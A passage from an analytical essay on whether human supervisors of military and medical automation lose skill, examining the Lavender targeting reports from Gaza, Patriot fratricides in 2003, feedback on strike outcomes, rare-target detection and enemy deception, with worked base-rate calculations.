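This figure is the share of flagged people whom the staff considered correctly flagged. It does not cover militants the system missed. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample had contained 300 people, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 through chance alone.

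The choice of standard is a bigger problem than the sample size. The Israeli staff who did the checking were the nearest equivalent to Elmore's expert panel, but Elmore's experts examined the tissue itself, and Abraham does not report what evidence the staff used. If they relied on the same phone records and intercepted messages as the software, their check would mainly show that they and the software interpreted the data alike.

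They also did not check whether each person was a lawful target. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so people with ties to it included police officers and civil defence workers. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included such civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If 90 people on a hypothetical list of 100 were affiliated with Hamas, and a fifth of those 90 had purely civilian jobs, only 72 would be fighters. The list would score 90% if every affiliate counted as correct, and 72% if only fighters did. Abraham's article mixes the two definitions by describing the sample as a test of affiliation but elsewhere treating the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing.

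The threshold also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Lowering a threshold usually increases the share of mistakes, so one early sample could not establish how accurate later lists were. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that any advertised success rate can mislead when a system keeps learning from changing data.

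The limits on civilian deaths also changed. Officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five and later rose again. A trainer could score reviewers against such a limit, but approving the same strike, with ten expected civilian deaths, would then be correct one week and wrong the next.

Some of Lavender's reported errors did have a clear right answer. B. said most of them occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and the army bombed whoever was carrying it. These were mistakes about physical identity. The Post's reporting on facial recognition also separates identity from status. A soldier said the software's matches to photographs of Hamas members seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed these people were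 still active members.

### The dispute over 20 seconds

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, and hearing a voice was enough to confirm it. This check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Its reply to the Guardian describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one.

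Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the reports. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of cadets at the US military academy at West Point, they call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They believe Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted, and they cite the Post investigation.

That investigation only partly supports them. It reports that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But it also reports that the army cut the required human intelligence from two pieces to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction, and at times the only required check was that the target was male. The NZ Herald reprint agrees with B on this last point.

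The IDF describes its rules, while the officers describe what happened in particular units and weeks, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Abraham's sources don't fully agree either. He dates the general approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, but another officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Most likely, review times varied widely, and some reviewers, for some period, spent only seconds. Outsiders can't establish how common this was. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, noted in The National (2024) that the Israeli military had not given independent access to its system.

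Omand also argued that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set, not a malfunctioning machine. Ben Daniel (2026) gives the software a larger role in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The two views are compatible, because a signature on every target can document a review even if the rules made that review worthless.

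Omand's point matters most for an officer interested in skill. B. and others said they had to treat the system's output almost as an order. A reviewer who follows an instruction to check only a target's sex has not lost the ability to check more. Even if every detail in Abraham's account is true, Lavender is therefore weak evidence of deskilling and better evidence of how an institution can stop requiring a skill.

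### Which findings survive

Findings about recognising physical objects are the most likely to carry over. A trainer can show an air-defence crew recorded radar tracks whose identity is known, with the automation on and off, and count the errors. An army could repeat the Polish comparison in a unit that searches drone footage for rocket launchers, if someone later confirmed what was on the ground.

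Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one type of military system do not always apply to another. The same caution applies to different tasks within one job. A reviewer of target lists may have to match a face, interpret a conversation and decide whether someone is a fighter, and an examiner can score the first two far more easily than the third. The Post reports that an Israeli audit found language software less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the code from references to the fruit. If analysts became worse at interpreting conversations after years of relying on software, a language test with known answers could detect the decline.

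For judgments about legal status, an examiner can usually measure only agreement, either between reviewers who decide the same file or between one reviewer's decisions on it a month apart. Automation can make agreement misleading, because reviewers who all defer to the same software will agree more often even when it is wrong. Elmore's 115 pathologists would probably have agreed more if each had first seen the same suggested diagnosis.

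An officer should therefore not apply a percentage measured in cockpits or clinics to decisions about who is a fighter, and especially not to decisions about how many civilian deaths are excessive. People may well get worse at such decisions when software does most of the work, but an army could lose that ability without any test score falling.

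## Ask whether the supervisor ever learns the outcome

Even when a decision has a right answer, a supervisor can learn from it only if he finds out what the answer was. Experience makes people more accurate in some jobs but only more confident in others. Psychologists largely agree on why, and an officer can use their explanation to test the common hope that people who supervise machines for long enough become good at it.

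### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They trust an expert's intuition if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, so that cues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

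Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. Roulette players don't meet the first condition. Waters and Gobet point out in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that a roulette player gets instant, accurate feedback on every spin but learns nothing, because the wheel has no pattern. Waters and Gobet add that an organisation can improve feedback but can't make an irregular task regular.

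Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as a regular but uncertain environment, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. They give no evidence for this, and the claim fits poorly with Lindsay's argument that war lacks the stable conditions of civilian life. Each view may be right about different tasks. Ballistic missiles follow the same physics in every war, whereas the habits that mark someone as a militant can change within a month. For tasks like tracking missiles, the second condition, the chance to learn from outcomes, is more likely to fail.

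The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly connected to the judgment that produced the outcome, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early 20th century who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The physician's predictions always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

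*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) also describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. He sees how his hires perform but never learns how the applicants he rejected would have done. A reviewer of target lists is in much the same position. A strike he approves may produce evidence about who was there, but if he rejects a target, he will rarely find out whether he let a fighter go.

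Feedback can also fail to reduce a person's confidence in their judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

### How the answer gets back

A pilot first learns the outcome of an action from the aircraft. If he raises the nose too far, the airspeed drops within seconds. After the flight, many airlines use software to flag events such as hard landings in the recorded data, and staff may then discuss them with the crew. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially so that others can learn from them.

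Most of this feedback is about how the flight went, however, and on a normal day the automation does most of the flying. If the flight computer follows the route correctly, a pilot who has lost track of his position sees the same display as one who knows where he is. This may be why the pilots Casner and colleagues tested could fly for years without discovering how badly they would navigate by radio beacon.

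An endoscopist gets a laboratory result within days for each growth he removes, but none for a growth he overlooks. He may learn of an overlooked growth only years later, if the patient develops cancer and returns to the same hospital. The adenoma detection rate provides some of the missing feedback. A doctor whose rate is far below that of colleagues with similar patients is probably missing growths, even if nobody can identify which ones.

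The Polish endoscopists could have received laboratory results throughout the study and seen no sign that their detection rate was falling, because the laboratory tested only growths that someone had found. So even in a hospital, feedback may not protect doctors' skill at finding growths.

The first step in learning a strike's outcome is battle damage assessment, in which analysts use images and other intelligence to judge whether the weapon hit its target and what it destroyed. This can confirm that a house collapsed without establishing who lived there. A supervisor of armed drones often sees the explosion on video but may not learn who died. A loitering munition destroys its own camera on impact, so its supervisor may need another aircraft to see the result.

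If someone then reports civilian deaths, the military may open a civilian-harm inquiry. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the US process. Staff compare the allegation with strike records, video, intelligence and outside reports to decide whether it is more likely than not that civilians were harmed. The rules list six purposes for these inquiries, including helping the institution learn and informing its leaders, but they don't include telling the person who approved the target.

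### Count the scored decisions

A simple measure makes these jobs comparable:

scored decisions per year = decisions per year × share with a determinable answer × share of those answers that reach the person

The values below are assumptions to show how the measure works. For the endoscopist, one examination counts as one decision. The reviewer handles 20 proposed targets a day for 200 days, fewer per day than the dozens that B. described to Abraham.

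| Assumed values | Endoscopist | Target-list reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 500 | 4,000 |
| Share with a determinable answer | 40% (the doctor removes tissue for the laboratory) | 2% (someone later establishes who was there) |
| Share of those answers that reach the person | 95% | 5% |
| Scored decisions per year | 190 | 4 |

The reviewer makes eight times as many decisions as the endoscopist but learns the answer to about one-fiftieth as many. Even if we guess fairly generously that investigators could determine 10% of the answers and that a quarter of those reached the reviewer, the reviewer would learn 100 answers, compared with the endoscopist's 190.

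By the same calculation, if the army passed on every answer it already had, the reviewer would receive 80 instead of 4, with no new investigations.

More answers help less if they are a biased selection. If all four of the reviewer's answers come from complaints about civilian deaths, he hears only about mistaken approvals and may become too cautious. If he heard only about successful strikes, he could become too willing to approve. The endoscopist's 190 answers have a similar bias, since they all concern growths he found.

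### What militaries find out about their strikes

No published figure shows how often reviewers learn the truth about a target, but investigations of airstrikes suggest that they rarely do. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the strikes by the US-led coalition had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157, a rate 31 times lower. The journalists visited only some parts of the country, so their rate may not hold for the whole campaign, but the choice of places is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

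One of those strikes destroyed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul in 2015, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition had posted a video of the strike online, describing the target as a car-bomb facility. Anyone who judged the strike by that video would have counted a mistake as a success. This case is closer to the typhoid doctor's, because the feedback was misleading rather than just missing.

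A two-year study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, published in 2020, reviewed more than 200 US military investigations into civilian harm. Investigators had visited the site in only about one in six cases, according to two researchers writing in Just Security.

The Department of War concluded that US operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three airstrikes in Yemen. The units did not visit any of the three sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The department used intelligence, images and public reports, which it considers reliable. But for the strike near Saada, its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while its text reverses the two numbers. Another 15 incidents in Yemen, all reported by non-governmental organisations, remained open in February 2026.

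The outcome of a strike can also take years to establish. US Africa Command reopened the case of an April 2018 airstrike in Somalia after civil society organisations supplied new information. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy, as well as the woman and child whose deaths it had already acknowledged. By then, the person who approved the strike might have changed jobs several times or left the military.

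Supervisors may not learn the outcome of a strike even when everyone acts in good faith, because an investigator often can't reach a house in enemy territory. The endoscopist, by contrast, sends his samples to a laboratory he works with every week. A military can still make the problem better or worse through the staff and systems it pays for.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and learn from it. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). Officials then proposed major changes. The secretary announced no decision, but parts of the department cut funding for a civilian-harm database due to start in October 2025 and stopped holding steering committee meetings. Many specialists left or moved to other work. Army Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon also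 asked Congress to repeal the law that requires its civilian protection centre.

In March 2026 ProPublica reported that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. A spokesman denied to the Associated Press that only one person had the job, but gave no other number. After cuts like these, the military can determine the outcome of a smaller share of strikes. Without a shared database, investigators also have a harder time connecting a finding with the people who made the original decision.

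### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school's site had been hit.

Finding the cause took much longer. The California broadcaster KEYT reported signs within about a week that outdated intelligence was partly to blame, because the military believed the site was an Iranian naval base. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but an official said the failures went back years and needed further study. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School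 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

The people involved may have learned more than the public did, since the military can share a secret report internally. But a reviewer can learn that a decision was wrong without learning which judgment to change. If the file on the site was years out of date, a reviewer who read it carefully and one who barely looked at it could both have approved the target, and neither would learn from news of the deaths what to do differently.

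Minab also received far more attention than most strikes. If a bomb kills four people in one house, foreign journalists may never come, and the reviewer is much less likely to learn of the deaths. The case provides evidence about feedback but little about automation, since sources told The New York Times (2026) that human error was the likely cause.

### Air defence can replay its mistakes

An air-defence crew can get much better feedback than a target-list reviewer. The system can record radar tracks and operators' actions, and it is often easy to establish later what a tracked object was. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, investigators could compare what the Aegis system had displayed with what the crew did. Kahneman and Klein recount that the Navy responded with a research programme on decision-making under stress.

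A recording also lets many people learn from one event. A trainer can show the same engagement to 100 operators, ask each whether to fire, and give them the answer minutes later. On a quiet day, a crew can also practice by classifying passing aircraft from their radar tracks and then checking the flight plans.

Hogarth and Soyer tested a version of this idea with probability problems that people usually get wrong. Participants who experienced a series of simulated outcomes judged the probabilities quite accurately. Estimating odds differs from identifying an aircraft, but the result supports the view that an organisation can create kind conditions when real work does not provide them.

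If a trainee waits longer or sends another radio warning during a replay, the recording can't show how the aircraft's pilot would have responded. The original crew also learns nothing from the recording until someone shows it to them.

### What supervisors learn without feedback

It is therefore reasonable to hope that supervision builds new skills in an air-defence crew that regularly reviews its decisions. There is much less reason to hope this for a reviewer who learns whether he was right only four times a year. He will still get faster with the software and learn which proposals his commander tends to accept. Both skills are useful, but a superior could easily mistake them for accuracy.

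The reviewer may also grow more confident. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure of a judgment when the information fits together, even if all of it is weak. So a reviewer who checks a rating against the same phone records the software used may feel that two sources agree.

Experience can also improve one part of the job and not another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Reviewing targets involves both kinds of work. A reviewer might get better at spotting rocket launchers in images without getting better at judging whether a man is a fighter. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, consider it normal, and warn that professionals often can't tell where their own skill ends.

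The same reasoning limits claims about deskilling. If reviewers never received enough feedback to develop a reliable sense of who was a fighter, they had no such sense to lose, though they could still lose careful habits, such as insisting on a second, independent source. An officer should not blame software for a decline in judgment until he knows whether experienced reviewers were more accurate than beginners before it arrived.

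## Count how often real engagements and real errors occur

Supervisors can learn from feedback only on events that happen, and in air defence these may be very rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that about 60 Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. That is one missile for every 200 days a battery stood watch, so most crews probably never fired at one.

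When an event is rare, people stop practising what it requires of them and are more likely to miss it when it comes. Casner and colleagues' pilots, for example, did badly at beacon navigation after they had stopped doing it. Trainees in the 1971 study forgot procedures within four months, less time than the average wait for a missile in Iraq. Patriot crews do drill between engagements, but Hawley warns that simulators reproduce extreme situations poorly, and those are the ones that call for a skilled person. The Army also moves operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the test script.

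### People miss what they seldom see

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases showing cancer from the usual 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that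 the group had missed in its daily work.

Besides the difference in rarity, the doctors in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. But daily work may also involve interruptions that a laboratory session does not.

There are two possible reasons why someone misses more targets. They may be less able to tell a target from its background, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

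d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets the person reports, and F is the share of harmless cases the person reports as targets. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, d′, rises as the person gets better at telling targets from harmless cases. The criterion, c, rises as the person becomes more reluctant to report a target.

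In daily work, the radiologists reported cancer in 70% of the cancer cases and 20% of the healthy ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of 0.16. In the laboratory they reported it in 88% and 27%, for a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.28. They were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. They may also have discriminated less well, but 100 images are too few to be sure.

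A larger body of evidence suggests that rarity only makes people more reluctant to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. It did not reliably change sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller.

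An exam in which half the tracks are hostile may mislead an officer who wants to measure deskilling. A crew may score well on it and still miss the one hostile track in a quiet month. The exam would correctly show that the crew can recognise a missile, but not how readily it will report one on duty.

Experience offers little protection against errors on rare cases. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021, *When experience does not promote expertise*) had people compare faces with identity cards and varied the share of fake cards from 10% to 90%. Professional screeners and untrained people both accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare, and wrongly rejected a larger share of the genuine cards when those were rare. The first experiment included only 24 professionals, but two more experiments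 also found no benefit from experience.

Feedback can make this problem worse, although it generally helps people learn. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the answer after every decision, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find. In the same way, a crew that practises on passing airliners and then checks the flight plans could become less willing to believe that anything is hostile, even as it gets better at recognising airliners. Trainers can offset this by inserting test images.

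Most of these experiments made the target appear in 2% to 5% of cases, far more often than a missile appeared over Iraq. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, an analysis of millions of trials from a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less reason to be careful than soldiers do, so the direction of the effect is a better guide to how soldiers would perform than its size.

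### What a long watch does to attention

People also tend to miss more signals the longer they watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell within half an hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows similar declines in three laboratories. Within two hours, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

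Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. Mackworth also found that urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a commander's lecture on alertness after a missed track is unlikely to help.

Researchers still disagree about what declines when people start missing signals. In the 1960s Broadbent and Gregory attributed the misses to a growing reluctance to report signals, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Others suggested that people stop looking for a while. According to the review, a spell of inattention reduces both correct and false reports, so it can look like a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity.

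Mackworth's observers had to spot a faint signal themselves. Patriot's software announces a threat, so a bored crew is unlikely to miss the alarm. The crew is more likely to have lost track of which aircraft are nearby and what they are doing, and so can't judge whether the alarm makes sense. Hawley interprets General Vane's "one minute of panic" this way.

Research on rare targets and long watches mostly predicts that people will overlook an enemy. In 2003, however, Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas it defended, and its crews killed three allied airmen.

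### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery wrongly identified the Tornado, which was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

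An aircraft can normally identify itself as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's equipment for this had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a power failure was the suspected cause and that the equipment had seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. The Patriot battery was also in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working on its own because of a communications problem, not that its software was deciding alone. Its crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired under their self-defence rules, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

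Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

By then, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft.

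The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or did not remember that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, launchers fire once they are ready, and the first available one did. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile, but it found and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

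Hawley counts two mistaken shootdowns in 11 engagements. Ding counts three incidents in 12 because he includes the F-16 case, in which Patriot did not fire.

### Poor training or poor software

Hawley blames the Army's training and its uncritical trust in the machine. Before the war, the Army taught crews to believe the system without question, drilled them in fixed procedures, and certified them when they could carry those out. They had little chance to learn when the software was likely to be wrong. In Hawley's view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its operating mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considered unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

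Ding, a political scientist, traces the causes back much further, to how the Pentagon bought software. It usually used a "waterfall" method, in which officials fixed the requirements, a contractor wrote the program, and operators tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. The Army and the contractor, Raytheon, could therefore know about a fault and leave it in place. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

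The two explanations conflict on whether a better crew would have held fire. Ding doubts that more experience would have helped much, because operators had so little time and information to overrule the software. His argument is persuasive for the Tornado, which gave no identification signal and flew a path that met the software's criteria. But he also reports that the Army had left this known confusion out of operator training. A crew that had practised with descending aircraft might have waited a few more seconds.

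Hawley's account fits the F/A-18 case better, because a director who understood the automatic mode would probably have given a different order. But a clearer display might have prevented the same mistake, and more training would not have stopped the radars from producing ghost tracks.

Hawley and Ding also disagree less than they seem to. Ding cites Hawley's view that the Pentagon's acquisition process was the biggest obstacle to safer Patriot performance, and *Patriot Wars* also criticises the waterfall method. The evidence supports both causes, and an army that fixed only one would still face a large risk.

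Neither explanation involves deskilling, and practice with the automation switched off would not have taught the tactical director what the automatic mode would do.

### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms

The Defense Science Board also pointed out that Patriot's automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. There were about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio the Board rounds to 4,000 to one.

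Suppose that software recognises every missile but mistakes 0.1% of friendly flights for one. It produces nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms are true. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (s × b) ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of real targets that set off an alarm, and f is the share of harmless cases that do. The table assumes perfect detection and a 0.1% error rate in all three settings. In the clinic, 28% of patients have the condition, close to the share in which the Polish endoscopists found adenomas before they used AI. The drone attacks are hypothetical.

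| | Iraq, 2003 | Clinic with 1,000 patients | Heavy drone attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Harmless cases | 41,000 | 720 | 500 |
| False alarms at 0.1% | 41 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 18% | 99.7% | 99.95% |

A doctor who trusts every alarm in this clinic is almost always right, but a Patriot crew that did the same with equally good software would mostly shoot at friendly aircraft. If the crew instead rejected nine out of ten false alarms and never rejected a real missile, about four false alarms would remain, and 69% of the alarms it accepted would be true. To tell false alarms from real ones this well, the crew needs information that the software has not already used, such as flight schedules or a call to another unit.

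The calculation is greatly simplified, and its 0.1% figure is assumed, not measured from Patriot. Patriot fired at two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005%, and nine of its 11 engagements were against real missiles. But crews may have rejected other false alarms, so the software's error rate could have been higher.

The calculation also assumes that each flight had only one chance to cause a false alarm, but several batteries could observe the same flight, and the Board estimates possibly millions of observations. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms. Flights were not equally risky either, since many never came near a battery and few resembled a missile as closely as the Tornado did. The nine real targets are all ballistic missiles, whereas the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The calculation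 simplifies the clinic too, because colonoscopy software can mark several harmless spots in one patient.

Even so, "our software is wrong once in a thousand cases" tells an officer very little until someone counts the friendly aircraft.

### When engagements become common

Nine missiles in a month is no longer typical. Norsk Luftvern's *Patriot Missile Systems* (2025) describes the engagements of 2020 to 2025 as the fullest combat record in the system's history. In Ukraine, Patriot has shot down Russian fighters at ranges of nearly 100 miles and a hypersonic Kinzhal missile over Kyiv. In the Red Sea, Houthi forces repeatedly attacked ships with drones and missiles. During that campaign, in December 2024, US Central Command said the cruiser USS Gettysburg had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18. B. told Abraham that he handled dozens of proposed targets a day in Gaza. In March 2026, Iranian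 drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace, early in a campaign whose pace itself strained supervisors.

The main problem for these supervisors is a heavy workload, not boredom. They get plenty of practice, so studies of unpractised skills are a poor guide to their performance. Tiredness, haste and the expectations they form matter more.

In the drone column of the table, only about one alarm in 2,000 is false. Attacks are now common, and the supervisor has to catch the machine's errors, which are rarer than the items that players of the luggage game usually missed. Each correct approval also makes the next one easier to give. In Weatherford and colleagues' study, screeners wrongly rejected more genuine cards when genuine cards were rare. A crew that sees mostly enemy drones may similarly be too ready to call a friendly aircraft hostile.

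The rarity of errors is a milder problem for reviewers of target lists. If Lavender's disputed 90% accuracy figure were correct, one proposal in ten would be wrong, the same share as the fake cards in Weatherford and colleagues' low-prevalence test. A reviewer who looked at 50 proposals a day would see about five errors, which is enough for regular practice, but only if someone told the reviewer which proposals were wrong.

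On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US officials called an apparent friendly fire incident. All six crew members survived. Early statements blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which made the case look similar to the 2003 losses. But Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays reports that the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to activity in the area. Officials had not confirmed this when he wrote. The incident is not evidence about automation unless investigators find that an automated system misidentified the jets.

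## Ask whether someone is trying to deceive the supervisor

The error rates cited so far are for software that nobody is trying to fool. Unlike weather or a tumour, an enemy studies the person looking for it, and can learn which cases a weapon system handles worst and produce more of them. A peacetime test averages reliability over cases that no enemy chose, so its result can be accurate and still be of little use to an officer in a war.

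The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that these systems are especially vulnerable when opponents try to deceive them. The supervisor is supposed to catch the resulting errors, so the officer also needs to know how often deception fools both the system and the supervisor.

### How an enemy changes the average

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary cases but on only 40% of the cases an enemy has prepared to fool it. If q is the share of prepared cases, then:

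accuracy = 95% × (1 − q) + 40% × q

Suppose also that a supervisor catches 80% of the machine's errors on ordinary cases but only 20% on prepared ones, because a disguise that fools the camera may also fool a person looking at the camera's picture.

| Share of prepared cases | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 95% | 89.5% | 78.5% | 67.5% |
| Machine is wrong and the supervisor misses it | 1% | 5.7% | 15.1% | 24.5% |

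In an invented example, when the share of cases prepared by an enemy rises from zero to 30%, the machine makes about four times as many errors, but 15 times as many get past both the machine and the supervisor. The pattern holds whenever the same disguise works on both. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, but an enemy looks for cases where both fail.

Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula doesn't solve this problem, because an enemy who learns what the army has prepared for can change the share of each kind of case. The safest figure to plan with is the supervisor's accuracy on the kind of case he judges worst, among those the enemy can produce in quantity. Actual accuracy will usually be better, because disguises cost money, some fail, and most of the farmers, drivers and airline pilots a supervisor sees aren't trying to fool anyone.

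### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

When NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, the Serbian forces hid their tanks and set out decoys. Near the end of the 78-day campaign, American military leaders claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) recounts how NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, cut the count to 110 and then, after a review, to 93. Only 26 of those were total losses. The Serbian commander admitted to losing 13.

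The Independent reported how the reviewers sorted pilots' 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. They found 26 wrecks and confirmed another 67 strikes from other sources. Of the remaining claims, 19 were duplicates, nine were strikes on decoys, and 60 could not be confirmed. Excluding duplicates, decoys account for at least nine of 162 strikes (6%), and as many as 69 (43%) if every unconfirmed strike hit one. NATO could not narrow this range even though 200 people worked on the review for nine weeks, according to *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000).

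The figure of 93 is also disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a consultant to the Air Force, calls it conservative because every strike needed a second source. A critic replied in a letter to the magazine that the team had made a case for only 77 and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 multiple hits. The low Serbian figure is no more reliable, because the Serbs had weeks to remove damaged vehicles before investigators arrived.

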